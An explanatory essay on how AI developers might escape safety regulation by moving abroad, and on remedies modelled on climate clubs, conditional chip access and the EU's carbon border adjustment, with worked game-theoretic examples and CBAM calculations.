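# Clubs, border adjustments and conditional access as remedies for AI regulatory arbitrage

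## How AI rules are escaped, and the three kinds of remedy proposed

Regulatory arbitrage means choosing where or how to carry on an activity so that laxer rules apply. Shipowners do this when they register ships under flags of convenience. AI companies can do something similar, since they can train a model in one country and sell its services in nearly all the others. As governments begin to regulate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, some officials and researchers fear that developers will operate from elsewhere, or that foreign rivals under looser rules will take business from those who stay. Several proposals would remove that advantage by making access to something developers need, such as a large market or advanced chips, conditional on comparable safety rules. They borrow from climate policy, drawing on the economist William Nordhaus's idea of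 a club of states that penalises outsiders and on the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), a charge on the carbon emitted in producing certain imports. No government has yet founded an AI safety club with binding conditions of entry.

### What it costs to prove a model safe

The fear of regulatory arbitrage is strongest for affirmative safety rules, which require a developer to show that a system is safe before going ahead. Ordinarily, regulators must show that a product is dangerous before they can stop it.

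A company that trains a frontier model in a state with such a rule must file a safety case before release. This is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long written them. The main claim might be that the model cannot give an amateur substantial help in making a biological weapon. The company might support this with evidence that the model lacks the necessary knowledge, such as failed attempts by expert testers to draw it out. If the model has the knowledge, the company might instead show that its safeguards held when testers attacked them. The regulator can ask for more tests where the argument has a gap, and can refuse the release. If the company cannot make the case, it cannot release the model, even if nobody has shown that the model would do harm.

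Delay may cost more than testing. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) recounts how Chinese regulators held up Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, for roughly six months while they completed a compulsory security assessment.

### Leaving, and losing to a rival abroad

Whether a developer gains by moving depends on what the rule applies to. If it covers only training on the state's own territory, the developer gains whenever moving costs less than complying. Moving need not cost much, because the company can rent compute abroad (the chips and data centres used to train and run models, and the amount of calculation they supply) while its researchers stay where they are. A rule that applies according to the company's legal seat is harder to escape, though setting up a foreign subsidiary may be enough.

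If the state instead covers every model sold in its territory, moving saves the developer nothing, because it must comply wherever it did the training. It can still leave that market, and will do so if *C* is greater than *V*, the profit it makes there. The EU can therefore demand more than Switzerland, because its market is larger. Companies may still be able to avoid the rules by sitting in a permissive country and reaching a strict one through intermediaries, as Aryan Sharma, a law student, points out in Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026).

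A rule can also lose its effect when no developer moves. A developer that stays, pays *C*, and either raises its prices or releases six months late loses customers to a foreign rival that pays nothing. A condition on imports puts the two on equal terms in the strict state's own market, but the rival keeps its advantage in every other country. The state could restore its companies' competitiveness by letting them sell untested models abroad, but that would give up much of the rule's safety benefit.

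Climate economists use the term leakage for the part of a rule's intended effect that is lost because the activity moves to, or grows in, places without the rule. If a safety rule would have kept ten dangerous models off the world market and four reach it from elsewhere, leakage is 40 per cent. How much leakage matters depends on the kind of harm. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice harms its own users, and a state can protect them by controlling sales. But criminals can use a model that finds software flaws to attack a hospital in any country, wherever they bought it. To prevent this kind of harm, a state has to influence the developer abroad or persuade the government that hosts it to act.

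### Why governments hold back

Host governments have reasons not to help, including competition for investment. In *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (United Nations University, 2026), Tshilidzi Marwala describes a race to the bottom in which a country that demands strict stress tests loses developers to one that does not, until avoiding safety rules becomes a competitive advantage.

The other reason is free-riding, which means enjoying a benefit that others produce without contributing to it. This can happen even if companies cannot move. Suppose two states are each deciding whether to adopt a strict rule. The rule slows business in the state that adopts it, a loss of 4 units, but makes both states safer, a gain of 3 units each. If both adopt it, each ends up with 3 + 3 − 4 = 2. If only one does, it ends up with −1 and its neighbour gets 3. If neither does, both get 0. Whatever its neighbour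 does, a state is better off by one unit without the rule, so neither adopts it, even though both would be better off if both did. If companies can move, a state without the rule also gains business from a state with it.

Companies face a similar problem among themselves. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), each firm does too little safety research because the upfront costs are high and the benefits spill over to competitors. Arbitrage is a bigger problem for some AI rules than for others. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* lists it as one of four reasons for states to act together, along with harm across borders, uneven capacity to govern, and the need for systems to work together. By those criteria, the case for joint action is strong in overseeing compute providers and evaluating models, and weaker or mixed in data privacy and bias.

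### The rules in force at the end of 2026

The EU's AI Act has the widest reach. It has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Providers must document their models and publish summaries of the training content. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), those with the most advanced models must also address cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market, and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Gao (2026) notes in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that the Act also binds providers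 outside the EU if they supply the European market or if organisations in the EU use their systems' output. The Act therefore largely regulates sales, and a developer cannot escape that kind of rule by moving.

The EU has meanwhile postponed its duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment and credit scoring. These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules. The delay does not affect the duties on general-purpose models.

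Three US states have passed frontier laws, but only California's applies so far. New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027, according to KPMG. California trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check the claims. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, see this approach as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Illinois adds yearly independent audits (ABC7 Chicago, *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law*, 2026). John Bailey, in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), defends compulsory transparency as the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

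The federal government came close to something stronger. In spring 2026, after the AI company Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model because of its skill at finding software vulnerabilities, White House adviser Kevin Hassett described what was in effect affirmative safety, a process by which models are "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". The order that followed in June set up only a voluntary scheme for testing before release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. A Senate draft would go further by imposing a duty of care, letting the government block unsafe models, and overriding state laws. It was still under negotiation when Stan (2026) described it in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

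Since 2023, China has required security assessments before companies deploy generative AI, and 346 services had completed registration by March 2025. China's regime is the closest of these to advance approval, but its main purpose is to control content. Enforcement in 2026 focused on labels for AI-generated material and rules for particular sectors, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026).

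None of these laws requires a frontier developer to wait until a regulator has accepted its safety case for catastrophic risks. Much of the argument about clubs is therefore about a rule that governments might adopt if they worried less about losing developers.

### How much arbitrage there is

AI laws are so new that developers have had few rules to escape. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but that most risk management remained voluntary and only a few jurisdictions had begun to write it into law. Estimates of how many developers would leave to escape a strict rule therefore have to rely on theoretical models, companies' threats to leave and evidence from other industries.

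Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, took the first of these paths. They treat regulation as a game in stages: a government decides whether to regulate, companies comply or evade, the regulator pursues or tolerates the evaders, and companies may finally withdraw from the market. When many governments play at once, the game has four possible outcomes: separate national regimes that tolerate some evasion, harmonised rules, one strict market whose standard companies adopt everywhere (the "Brussels effect"), or a split into sealed national systems. They expect fragmentation, with some cooperation inside blocs of friendly states. They read President Trump's January 2025 order rescinding earlier safety measures as an invitation to developers to shift operations to the United States.

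Their framework describes what could happen but not how often it does. Their examples also show companies withholding products from strict markets rather than relocating. Google and Meta gave up the Chinese market over censorship, and Meta and Apple delayed or skipped launches of AI models in Europe. These decisions deprived residents of a service but did not require the companies to move any training.

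OpenAI warned the US government in March 2025 that "regulatory arbitrage" would move AI development to places with minimal oversight. In 2023 its chief executive had said that it might leave the EU if the rules proved too heavy, but it still operates there, and in August 2026 it was among the more than 180 signatories of the EU's voluntary code on labelling AI content. In a survey by the industry group Tech Nation, 43 per cent of British founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad. However, the survey covered start-ups of all kinds and asked about intentions, not actual moves, and the group's evidence focused on shortages of capital and talent.

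Abiri thinks politicians have accepted such warnings far too readily. He cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes Europe's lag in technology mainly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy law, restrictive immigration rules and rigid labour markets. He also cites a review of environmental regulation that found generally small effects on competitiveness. His most useful comparison is with medicines, whose makers must prove they are safe before selling them. After the US Congress reformed the system in 1992, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9. Requiring proof of safety can evidently be fairly quick where the regulator has staff and deadlines.

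These comparisons are weaker evidence about whether companies will relocate than about whether rules slow development. Drug makers comply with American rules wherever they are based because the rules attach to sales in a market they need. Factories are expensive to move, whereas a company can sell access to a model over the internet from almost anywhere. Abiri also cites a "sandbox", a supervised trial scheme for British financial firms, whose graduates attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. This is poor evidence about a rule that slows release, because regulators choose which firms enter the scheme and it eases the path to approval. He concedes that bad rules do harm. For example, the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law of 2010, added more than $50 billion a year to the industry's costs, and small banks bore a disproportionate share.

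One of his strongest points is that giving up safety for a lead gains very little, since the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. But a narrower gap also makes it more plausible that a developer that stays put will lose sales, because a six-month hold on its model could send its customers to a rival.

Regulatory arbitrage has so far had its clearest effect on the laws themselves. British ministers delayed a comprehensive AI bill partly because they feared it would scare off investment. In California, Governor Newsom vetoed the strict S.B. 1047 in 2024 after strong opposition from industry, and signed a lighter law a year later. New York then amended its own act to match California's, which IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, calls a "Sacramento Effect". The two states converged on a modest standard, though New York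 didn't undercut California as it would have in a race to the bottom. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while those that mirrored existing industry practice became law. Some of that may reflect sound objections to the bills, and the threat of departure was only one pressure among several. On this evidence, companies seem rarely to relocate to escape AI safety rules, but the fear that they will seems to delay or weaken those rules. If so, clubs and border conditions would help most before a law passes, by giving governments the confidence to pass it.

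### The three levers

One remedy is for a state or group of states to admit AI products to its market only if their developers, or the countries they come from, meet its safety conditions. This works against foreign rivals and companies that move abroad and still sell into that market, but it does nothing about a dangerous model that stays outside it.

Under conditional access, those who control chips, compute or frontier models provide them only to states and companies that accept oversight. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes preventing companies that refuse oversight from accumulating the chips needed for a frontier training run. Because a developer needs chips wherever it operates, this remedy can still reach it if it moves abroad. Existing American controls restrict the same supply of chips for national security reasons.

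Recognition instead lowers the cost of compliance. A state accepts another's rules, tests or certificates as sufficient, so a careful developer does not have to prove the same thing twice. Marwala would combine recognition with a condition on market access by using "governance passports", which are auditable records of how a developer trained, tested and monitored a model. A club combines recognition with denial, since its members accept one another's rules and withhold market access or supplies from everyone else.

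## Clubs of states: how penalties for outsiders change the decision to join

In the earlier example of two states, a strict rule cost its adopter 4 units and made each state safer by 3, so neither adopted it. Suppose that a state with the rule denies its neighbour something worth 1.5 units until the neighbour adopts it too. Once one state has adopted, the other gets 2 by following and only 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 by holding back, so it follows. If neither has adopted, the first to adopt still ends up with −1 unless the other follows, so both may wait. Anyone designing a club therefore has to decide how large the penalty should be and how to get the first members to join.

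Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, set out four conditions for a successful club. Members must share something that resembles a public good, such as the protection of a military alliance or the use of a golf course. Every member must be better off even after counting its dues. Members must be able to exclude or penalise outsiders at fairly low cost to themselves. Finally, no member should want to leave. The world trading system roughly fits, since its members keep their own trade barriers low in return for access to one another's markets. A climate treaty fails the third condition because nobody can shut a country out of a stable climate. Nordhaus therefore proposed tying the treaty to normal trade terms, which members can withhold from outsiders.

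### Why voluntary treaties stay weak

International law binds a state only to treaties it has accepted, so a climate treaty has to be worth joining. Suppose a ton of carbon dioxide does $25 of damage across the world. A country with a tenth of world output suffers roughly a tenth of that, or $2.50, so acting in its own interest it will pay for cuts that cost up to $2.50 a ton. In Nordhaus's simplest model, where countries differ only in size, each country's own carbon price equals its share of world output times the global damage per ton. The world's average carbon price is then 10 per cent of the efficient price with ten equal countries, and about 12 per cent with countries of their actual sizes.

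A treaty among a few countries helps a little. Two countries that act together count each other's damage as well as their own, so each raises its price to the sum of the two damages. A small calculation shows why the treaty does not then grow to include everyone. It uses Nordhaus's assumptions, with identical countries and costs that rise with the square of the emissions cut.

Units are chosen so that each ton cut anywhere is worth 1 to every country, and cutting *a* tons costs *a*²/2. A country acting alone cuts 1 ton. In a treaty of *m* countries, each member cuts *m* tons, so it receives *m*² in benefits at a cost of *m*²/2, for a net gain of *m*²/2. If it leaves, it still gets (*m* − 1)² from the remaining members' cuts, plus a net gain of ½ from its own smaller cut.

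| Countries in the treaty | Gain to a member that stays | Gain if it leaves and the others carry on |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

In Nordhaus's model of ten identical countries, a coalition of two is stable and a coalition of three is borderline. In any larger coalition, each member does better by leaving, although all ten would be far better off in a full treaty (50 each) than with no treaty (9.5 each). Nordhaus calls this the small coalition paradox. The countries end up in five pairs, which raises the average carbon price from a tenth of the efficient level to a fifth.

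He also tested the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate agreement. His simulations began with the industrial countries that took on binding targets and let each decide whether to stay, with no penalty for leaving. In every simulation, countries returned to the level of effort they would choose on their own.

Nordhaus thought paying reluctant countries to join would make treaties less stable. If three regions share a gain of 300 equally and a majority can change the split, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer one of them a better deal, and the bargaining can continue indefinitely. Nordhaus therefore ruled out side payments, allowing only that very poor countries might be exempt until their incomes rise.

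### What a tariff on outsiders does

In his proposed club, every member commits to a minimum carbon price, by whatever domestic means it likes, and charges the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of how much carbon went into the goods. The tariff is meant to make staying out expensive, whereas a levy on carbon content mainly protects domestic producers from cheaper foreign competitors.

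In his worked example, the United States decides whether to join a club with a $25 carbon price that all the other high-income countries have already joined. If it stays out, it spends $0.3 billion a year on cutting emissions and avoids $7.3 billion of climate damage, largely because of other countries' cuts. If it joins, it spends $11.9 billion and avoids $10.7 billion. Without a tariff, joining therefore costs it $8.2 billion a year. With a 4 per cent tariff, the United States loses a further $15.6 billion if it stays out, and gains $36.7 billion if it joins, from the tariffs it charges on the countries still outside.

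| US net benefit, $ billion a year | Stays out | Joins | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff on outsiders | 7.0 | −1.2 | −8.2 |
| 4 per cent tariff on outsiders | −8.6 | 35.5 | 44.1 |

Most of the change comes from the $36.7 billion in tariff income, which shrinks as other countries join and stop paying the tariff. Without that income, the United States would still join, but it would gain only 15.6 − 8.2 = $7.4 billion, much less than the table suggests.

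Countries that impose the tariff also profit from it, and members of any club are more likely to keep up a penalty that benefits them. Foreign sellers lower their prices to keep customers, so part of a small tariff falls on them. In Nordhaus's model, an extra 1 per cent American tariff on Chinese goods raises US national income by 0.1 per cent and lowers China's by 0.018 per cent. Nordhaus contrasts this with European sanctions on Russian energy companies, which also raise prices for Europeans.

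He then simulated 44 versions of the club, combining four carbon prices with eleven tariff rates from zero to 10 per cent, and looked for a stable membership among 15 regions covering the world. At a zero tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. At $25 a ton, a 3 per cent tariff was enough to capture all the potential gains from cooperation (he gives 2 per cent in his conclusion). At $50, that took about 5 per cent. At $100, most regions preferred to pay the tariff, and even a 10 per cent tariff did not bring them all in.

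At middling tariffs, the $100 club produced a lower average carbon price across the world than the $50 club. In the simple model, costs rise with the square of the carbon price, so quadrupling the price makes the cuts sixteen times as expensive, while the loss from a 5 per cent tariff stays the same. Few countries then join, and the tariffs of a club with few members affect little of the outsiders' trade. A strict standard with a small penalty can therefore achieve less than a moderate standard with the same penalty.

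Canada joined in 88 per cent of the 40 versions with a tariff, the EU in 83 per cent, the United States in 70, China in 63, India in 53 and South Africa in 45. The countries that stayed out most often had carbon-intensive economies, for which the dues were highest. Countries also differed in which common carbon price was best for them. With global damage at $25 a ton and a 5 per cent tariff, it was $9 for South Africa, $14 for China, $28 for the United States and $38 for the EU.

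### What happens when outsiders hit back

Several assumptions favour the club in these simulations. There is only one club, so outsiders cannot form their own. Outsiders do not retaliate, because Nordhaus assumes that governments have amended trade law to permit the tariff and forbid retaliation. Each country decides once, and a country that joins keeps its commitments. Nordhaus offered the results as an extended example, and warned that such a club would put the open trading system at risk.

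Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, dropped the assumption that outsiders do not retaliate. They built a trade model of 19 countries and regions and 18 industries from 2014 data. A core group of countries commits first. Its members trade freely with other members, and each sets the import and export taxes on outsiders that best serve its own interest. Leaving climate aside, the two taxes together typically come to about 17 per cent, well above anything Nordhaus tried. Outsiders respond with equivalent taxes of their own. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour then searched for the highest carbon price at which every country would still choose to join.

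| Core members | Highest carbon price with everyone in | Cut in global emissions |
|---|---|---|
| EU | $36 a ton | 13.4 per cent |
| EU and United States | $53 a ton | 18.6 per cent |
| EU, United States and China | $89 a ton | 28.0 per cent |

The ideal worldwide carbon tax would cut emissions by 41 per cent in the same model, and the largest core achieves about two thirds of that cut. Without a club, taxes on the carbon in imports would deliver only 3.4 per cent of what full cooperation could add. In the club led by the EU and the United States, the countries most dependent on those two markets join first, among them Canada, Brazil, South Korea and Turkey. Each new member increases the trade that the remaining outsiders stand to lose. China joins late, and India and Australia join last.

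The club therefore survives retaliation, at least in this model, though with a price below the ideal. But the model assumes that the core countries keep to the rules once they have committed, and the only check is that they end up better off than before. It doesn't explain why the EU and the United States would commit in the first place, and it excludes a rival club because outsiders retaliate one by one.

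Under the different assumptions in Bourany (2024), the best club for world welfare includes every country except Russia, with a carbon price of $100 and a 50 per cent tariff on outsiders. A high standard can evidently attract members if the penalty is severe enough, but a tariff of that size would be harder to adopt politically than the 3 or 4 per cent that made Nordhaus's proposal attractive. Dutta and Mateen (2025) view side payments more favourably than Nordhaus did. They find that a club has at most three members without such payments, but grows to half of all countries when members make voluntary payments to non-members.

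In *Climate Club Futures*, Nordhaus (2021) extended his model over many periods and found that ambitious climate goals require both trade penalties and rapid progress in low-carbon technology. Penalties alone cannot make countries accept very expensive emissions cuts, and without penalties countries still free-ride even when the technology is cheap. An equivalent for AI would be cheaper ways of showing that a model is safe, which would lower the cost of joining and so allow a stricter standard for the same penalty.

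The table of treaty sizes above also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that countries expect the others to carry on when one leaves. A member of the ten-country treaty that expects this would get 81.5 by leaving. If it expects the whole treaty to unravel, it would get only 9.5 by leaving, so it will stay. *Self-Enforcing Climate Coalitions for Farsighted Countries* (Vosooghi, Arvaniti and van der Ploeg, 2022) studies governments that anticipate such reactions, counting only those the other countries would really carry out. Much larger treaties then hold together without any tariff, and several can exist side by side. This result requires governments to predict one another well and, in its exact mathematical version, to be very patient. It weakens the claim that clubs must have penalties, though it would be hard to point to a climate treaty that has behaved this way.

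### The clubs that exist

The G7 and the German government launched the Climate Club in 2022. It has grown from the seven G7 countries to 46 members, partly because Germany recruited countries in the Global South to make it more representative. It imposes no tariff on outsiders. Unger, in *Climate club politics*, reviewed 136 publications and compared them with the alliances that governments have set up. She found no club of the kind Nordhaus described, and none that applies tariffs. She does not count the EU's carbon border levy as an exception, because it is a domestic measure.

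Most existing alliances share knowledge, give technical help and draw attention to neglected topics. Under the Global Methane Pledge, 160 countries agreed to cut methane by 30 per cent by 2030, but after four years few had produced concrete plans. Most members of the Powering Past Coal Alliance either burned no coal when they joined or had nearly given it up.

This record fits the prediction that clubs without penalties attract many members and require little of them. It also counts against the proposal itself, because no government has adopted the design, which has been available since 2015, even though the field has a measurable pollutant and decades of diplomacy.

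### Whether AI safety is the same kind of good

The argument applies to AI only if safety invites free-riding, as emission cuts do. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues find in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that it does so in part. Knowledge from safety research is usually a public good, because researchers publish it and one laboratory's use of it leaves no less for others. Compute, funding and specialist staff are not public goods, because whoever holds them can keep them from others and using them on one project leaves less for the rest.

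How much a club achieves depends partly on how its members' contributions add up. Emission cuts work by aggregate effort. A ton cut in Peru counts as much as a ton cut in Poland, so a club that covers 80 per cent of emissions gets most of the benefit. Some AI safety work, such as building shared testing standards, is similar. Preventing catastrophic misuse looks more like a weakest-link problem, where the result depends on the least careful participant. If four out of five frontier developers have good safeguards against helping to make a biological weapon, a terrorist can use the fifth. A club that covers most developers may therefore protect its members much less than its coverage suggests.

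The weakest-link case, in which the safety benefit appears only if both states adopt the rule, is more hopeful. If the benefit is now worth 6 to each state, each gets 6 − 4 = 2 when both adopt. A state that drops out gets 0, so neither has a reason to free-ride. Each must still trust the other to adopt, because a state that adopts alone loses 4. Such a club would need inspections that reassure its members more than it would need tariffs. Nordhaus noticed something related about a climate with a catastrophic threshold, a case he left out of his model because it raises different design problems. However, this reasoning works only for governments that believe in the danger. A government that thinks the catastrophe is unlikely, or trusts its own developers without any rule, will see a cost and little benefit.

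The third type is the best shot, where one success serves everyone, as with a reliable method for verifying what a model will do. A single rich state or company could pay for this, so no club is needed to produce it. It would also make a poor reward for membership, because if members withheld it, outsiders would build more dangerous models, which would harm members too. Blomquist and colleagues add that some safety research also makes models more capable, which gives states a reason not to share it.

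Nordhaus chose a carbon price as the common standard because it is a single number, so countries have only one thing to negotiate. AI safety has no such number. A club could require its members to make developers prove their models safe and to let a regulator block releases, but two states with the same law may enforce it very differently.

### What members could withhold, and at what price

An AI club could withhold more from outsiders than a climate club could. It could deny them access to its market, its chips and compute, or its frontier models, or refuse to recognize their tests. Outsiders can clearly be excluded, so the first half of Nordhaus's third condition holds.

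The second half, that exclusion should cost members little, is more doubtful. When members close their market to a foreign model, their businesses lose a supplier that may be better or cheaper. When they refuse to sell chips, their chipmakers lose sales. Both measures resemble energy sanctions, Nordhaus's example of a penalty that hurts those who impose it. Withholding recognition costs members much less, but it is also a mild penalty, because outsiders only have to pay for a second set of tests.

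Members could fall back on the tariff Nordhaus proposed for climate clubs and charge a small duty on all goods from states without adequate AI rules. The tariff would raise revenue, and the harm to each outsider would be proportional to its trade with members. It would also require a large change in trade law, and Nordhaus wrote that the approach "should not be used for every worthy initiative". A government proposing it for AI would have to persuade others that the danger is comparable to climate change.

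### Who would pay the dues

Every country emits carbon, so joining a climate club would cost every country something. Because only a few countries host frontier AI developers, most could join an AI safety club by doing little more than passing a law that applied to almost no one. Such a club could quickly sign up dozens of members but change very little, like the alliance of countries that had already given up coal.

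The most important members are those with the most to lose from joining, above all the United States and China. Like carbon-intensive economies in Nordhaus's simulations, they would face the highest dues and have the strongest reason to stay out. The United States also controls much of the supply of advanced chips, so a club that uses chips as leverage needs it as a founder. Without it, a club led by the EU would have to rely mostly on the EU's market. That is considerable leverage, but Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's results suggest that a club with only the EU at its core would have to accept the lowest standard of the three they tried.

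However, a large state keeps more of the benefit of its own rules. Blomquist and colleagues borrow the term "privileged group" for actors with enough resources and enough at stake to provide a public good whatever others do. The United States, with a large population that uses its own companies' models, might find a safety rule worthwhile even if every other country ignored it. This is plausible for a rule against models that harm their users, but less so for one that delays a model's release by six months while a foreign competitor releases its own.

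### When a state would join

These considerations fit into one inequality. A state gains by joining if

*S* + *R* + *sD* > *K*.

Here *K* is what the rule costs the state each year, including business lost to countries without it. *S* is the extra safety the state gains by adopting the rule, and *R* is what it saves by having its tests recognised. *D* is what the state would lose if every other country denied it the club's benefits, and *s*, between 0 and 1, is the share of that loss the present members can inflict. For simplicity, *S* and *R* do not vary with the size of the club.

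The following figures are illustrative, in billions of dollars a year. A state with a leading developer has *K* = 10, *S* = 2, *R* = 1 and *D* = 14. It joins if 14*s* is greater than 7, so the club has to control more than half of what the state could lose. A state with no frontier developer has *K* = 0.5, *S* = 0.1, *R* = 0.2 and *D* = 1, and joins if *s* is greater than 0.2. If members make the standard stricter, so that the first state's *K* doubles to 20 and its *S* to 4, that state joins only if 14*s* is greater than 15, which is impossible because *s* cannot be more than 1. Nordhaus's $100 problem is the same difficulty. Members would have to raise the penalty to 30 to bring the threshold back to a half.

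At first *s* is zero, and only states for which *S* + *R* is greater than *K* will join unprompted. In the example, neither state qualifies. A treaty could avoid this problem by taking effect only when enough states have signed, such as those that control half the market, so that no state takes on the obligations alone. Nordhaus left open how a club would start, but thought it might begin with either a large founding conference or a few countries that invite the rest.

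The inequality also leaves out whether members would carry out their threat. If denying access costs them 3 a year and the outsider's accession would be worth 5 to them, the threat is worth making as long as it might work. Once the outsider has plainly decided to stay out, members keep losing 3 a year, and their only reason to continue is to discourage others from leaving. Companies that have lost sales will press them to stop. A tariff that pays for itself does not have this weakness until the outsiders retaliate.

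### Cheating from inside

In Nordhaus's model, countries either join and comply or stay out. A developer in a member state can also accept the rules and secretly break them, for example by concealing a test that went badly. So a club needs penalties that make joining better than staying out and honesty better than cheating.

Suppose, again purely for illustration, that membership is worth $400 million a year to a developer and that following the rules costs it $200 million. Cheating would save that $200 million and bring in $100 million of extra sales, a gain of $300 million. Inspectors catch half of all cheats and wrongly punish an honest developer 5 per cent of the time, so cheating adds 45 percentage points to the risk of a fine. To deter cheating, the fine must be more than 300/0.45, or about $667 million. But if the fine rises above $4 billion, an honest developer's expected cost of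 being wrongly fined exceeds the $200 million it gains from membership, and it does better to stay out.

A fine between those two figures deters cheating without driving honest developers away. The range narrows as detection gets worse, and disappears if inspectors catch fewer than one cheat in eight. Better detection deters cheating without making honest developers more likely to leave, and fewer mistaken punishments help with both. A government faces a similar choice, because it can join the club and then overlook what its own developers do.

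Gersbach, Hummel and Winkler (2021), in *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club*, propose a way to make such penalties easier to collect. Each member pays a fee into a common fund when it joins and receives a yearly refund based on how much it has cut its emissions. A country that stops cutting forfeits its refund, so the others do not have to impose a tariff on it. An AI club could hold deposits from its members or their developers on the same terms. It would still need to check who had kept the rules, and checking a safety case is much harder than measuring coal use.

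## Border adjustment: how the EU prices imported carbon, and what could be adjusted for AI

Nordhaus's club would charge the same tariff on everything its members import from outsiders. A border adjustment charges only for a particular aspect of how an imported product was made, at the rate a domestic producer would have paid, so that a rule at home does not shift business to foreign competitors.

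If a steelworks outside Europe sells €70,000 worth of steel to the EU, a 3 per cent club tariff adds €2,100, however cleanly the steel is made. The charge ends only if the steelworks' government joins the club. A border adjustment charges more for steel made with higher emissions, so the steelworks can reduce its bill by cutting emissions, without waiting for its government. An import ban sets a minimum standard, and a producer that falls short cannot pay to be exempted.

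### How the EU calculates the bill

Under the EU Emissions Trading System, heavy industry must hold an allowance for each ton of carbon dioxide it emits. CBAM puts a matching charge on imports of cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. The European importer, not the foreign producer, owes the charge, and declares once a year how much it imported and how much carbon dioxide the producers emitted in making the goods.

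Inside the EU, officials count emissions factory by factory. They have no authority over a steelworks in India, so the European Commission devised a method that assigns emissions to each tonne of product, as its *On the application of the Regulation on the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2025) explains. The importer can declare the producer's own measurements, which an accredited verifier must check, or use default values that the Commission publishes for each product and country.

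The Commission deliberately sets the default emission values high, adding a mark-up to encourage importers to find the actual figures, according to Luxembourg's environment portal's *CBAM certificates and price*. Where it has no reliable data for a country, *Regulation (EU) 2025/2083* (2025) requires it to use the average of the ten exporting countries with the highest emission intensities. Producers with low emissions therefore gain by documenting them. During the trial period, when importers had to report but not pay, the share of imports with actual figures rose from 8 per cent in late 2023 to about 53 per cent by mid-2025. Much of that rise came in the third quarter of 2024, just after the Commission stopped accepting default values freely.

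The importer must surrender one certificate for each ton of carbon dioxide. The certificate's price follows the average at the EU's allowance auctions, and the European Commission's *Price of CBAM certificates* lists it as €75.36 for the first quarter of 2026. The importer deducts any carbon price the producer has already paid abroad.

Suppose an importer buys 100 tonnes of steel, and making each tonne released 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The EU carbon price is €75 per tonne of carbon dioxide, and the producer paid €20 per tonne at home.

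- Emissions: 100 × 2 = 200 tons
- Charge at the EU price: 200 × €75 = €15,000
- Already paid abroad: 200 × €20 = €4,000
- Left to pay: 200 × €55 = €11,000

The actual bill is lower for now, because the EU still gives its own steelmakers some free allowances and reduces what importers owe by an equivalent amount. If that reduction were 1.3 tons per tonne of steel, the importer would owe certificates for 70 tons instead of 200, or €5,250 instead of €15,000 before deducting the foreign price. The EU is withdrawing the free allowances in stages, and the full charge will apply from 2034.

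Only money the producer paid abroad counts towards the deduction. *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* (Haas, 2026) describes the rules the Commission issued in November, which cover carbon taxes and compulsory trading systems in China, India, South Korea, Türkiye and the United Kingdom, among others. Importers must subtract free allowances and rebates, and an independent certifier must confirm the payments. If the steelworks in the example received 80 per cent of its allowances free, it would have paid an average of €4 a ton instead of €20, and the bill before the EU's own reduction would be €14,200.

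If a government cuts its steel industry's emissions by regulation, without a carbon price, the EU makes no deduction from its border charge on that steel, though the lower emissions still reduce the charge. *When Climate Standards Become Trade Rules* (Wang, 2026) describes the credits for carbon prices paid abroad as deductions within a system the EU defines, and says they stop short of recognising another country's system as equivalent.

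Importers who bring in no more than 50 tonnes of covered goods a year are exempt, unless the goods are electricity or hydrogen. This exemption cuts the number of importers in the scheme from about 200,000 to 18,000, but the scheme still covers 99 per cent of the emissions. Importers can't avoid the limit by splitting a large order into small ones, because it applies to the year's total. Customs officers enforce the limit by refusing further goods from an importer who exceeds it without authorisation. An authorised importer who fails to surrender enough certificates owes a penalty of €100 a tonne, according to Mondaq's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) First Release of CBAM Certificate Price*.

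### What it has changed so far

Importers have been incurring liabilities since 1 January 2026, but none has yet bought a certificate. Sales open on 1 February 2027, and the first declarations are due by 30 September that year (Silva, 2026, *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*). Any effects so far come from companies and governments preparing for the charges.

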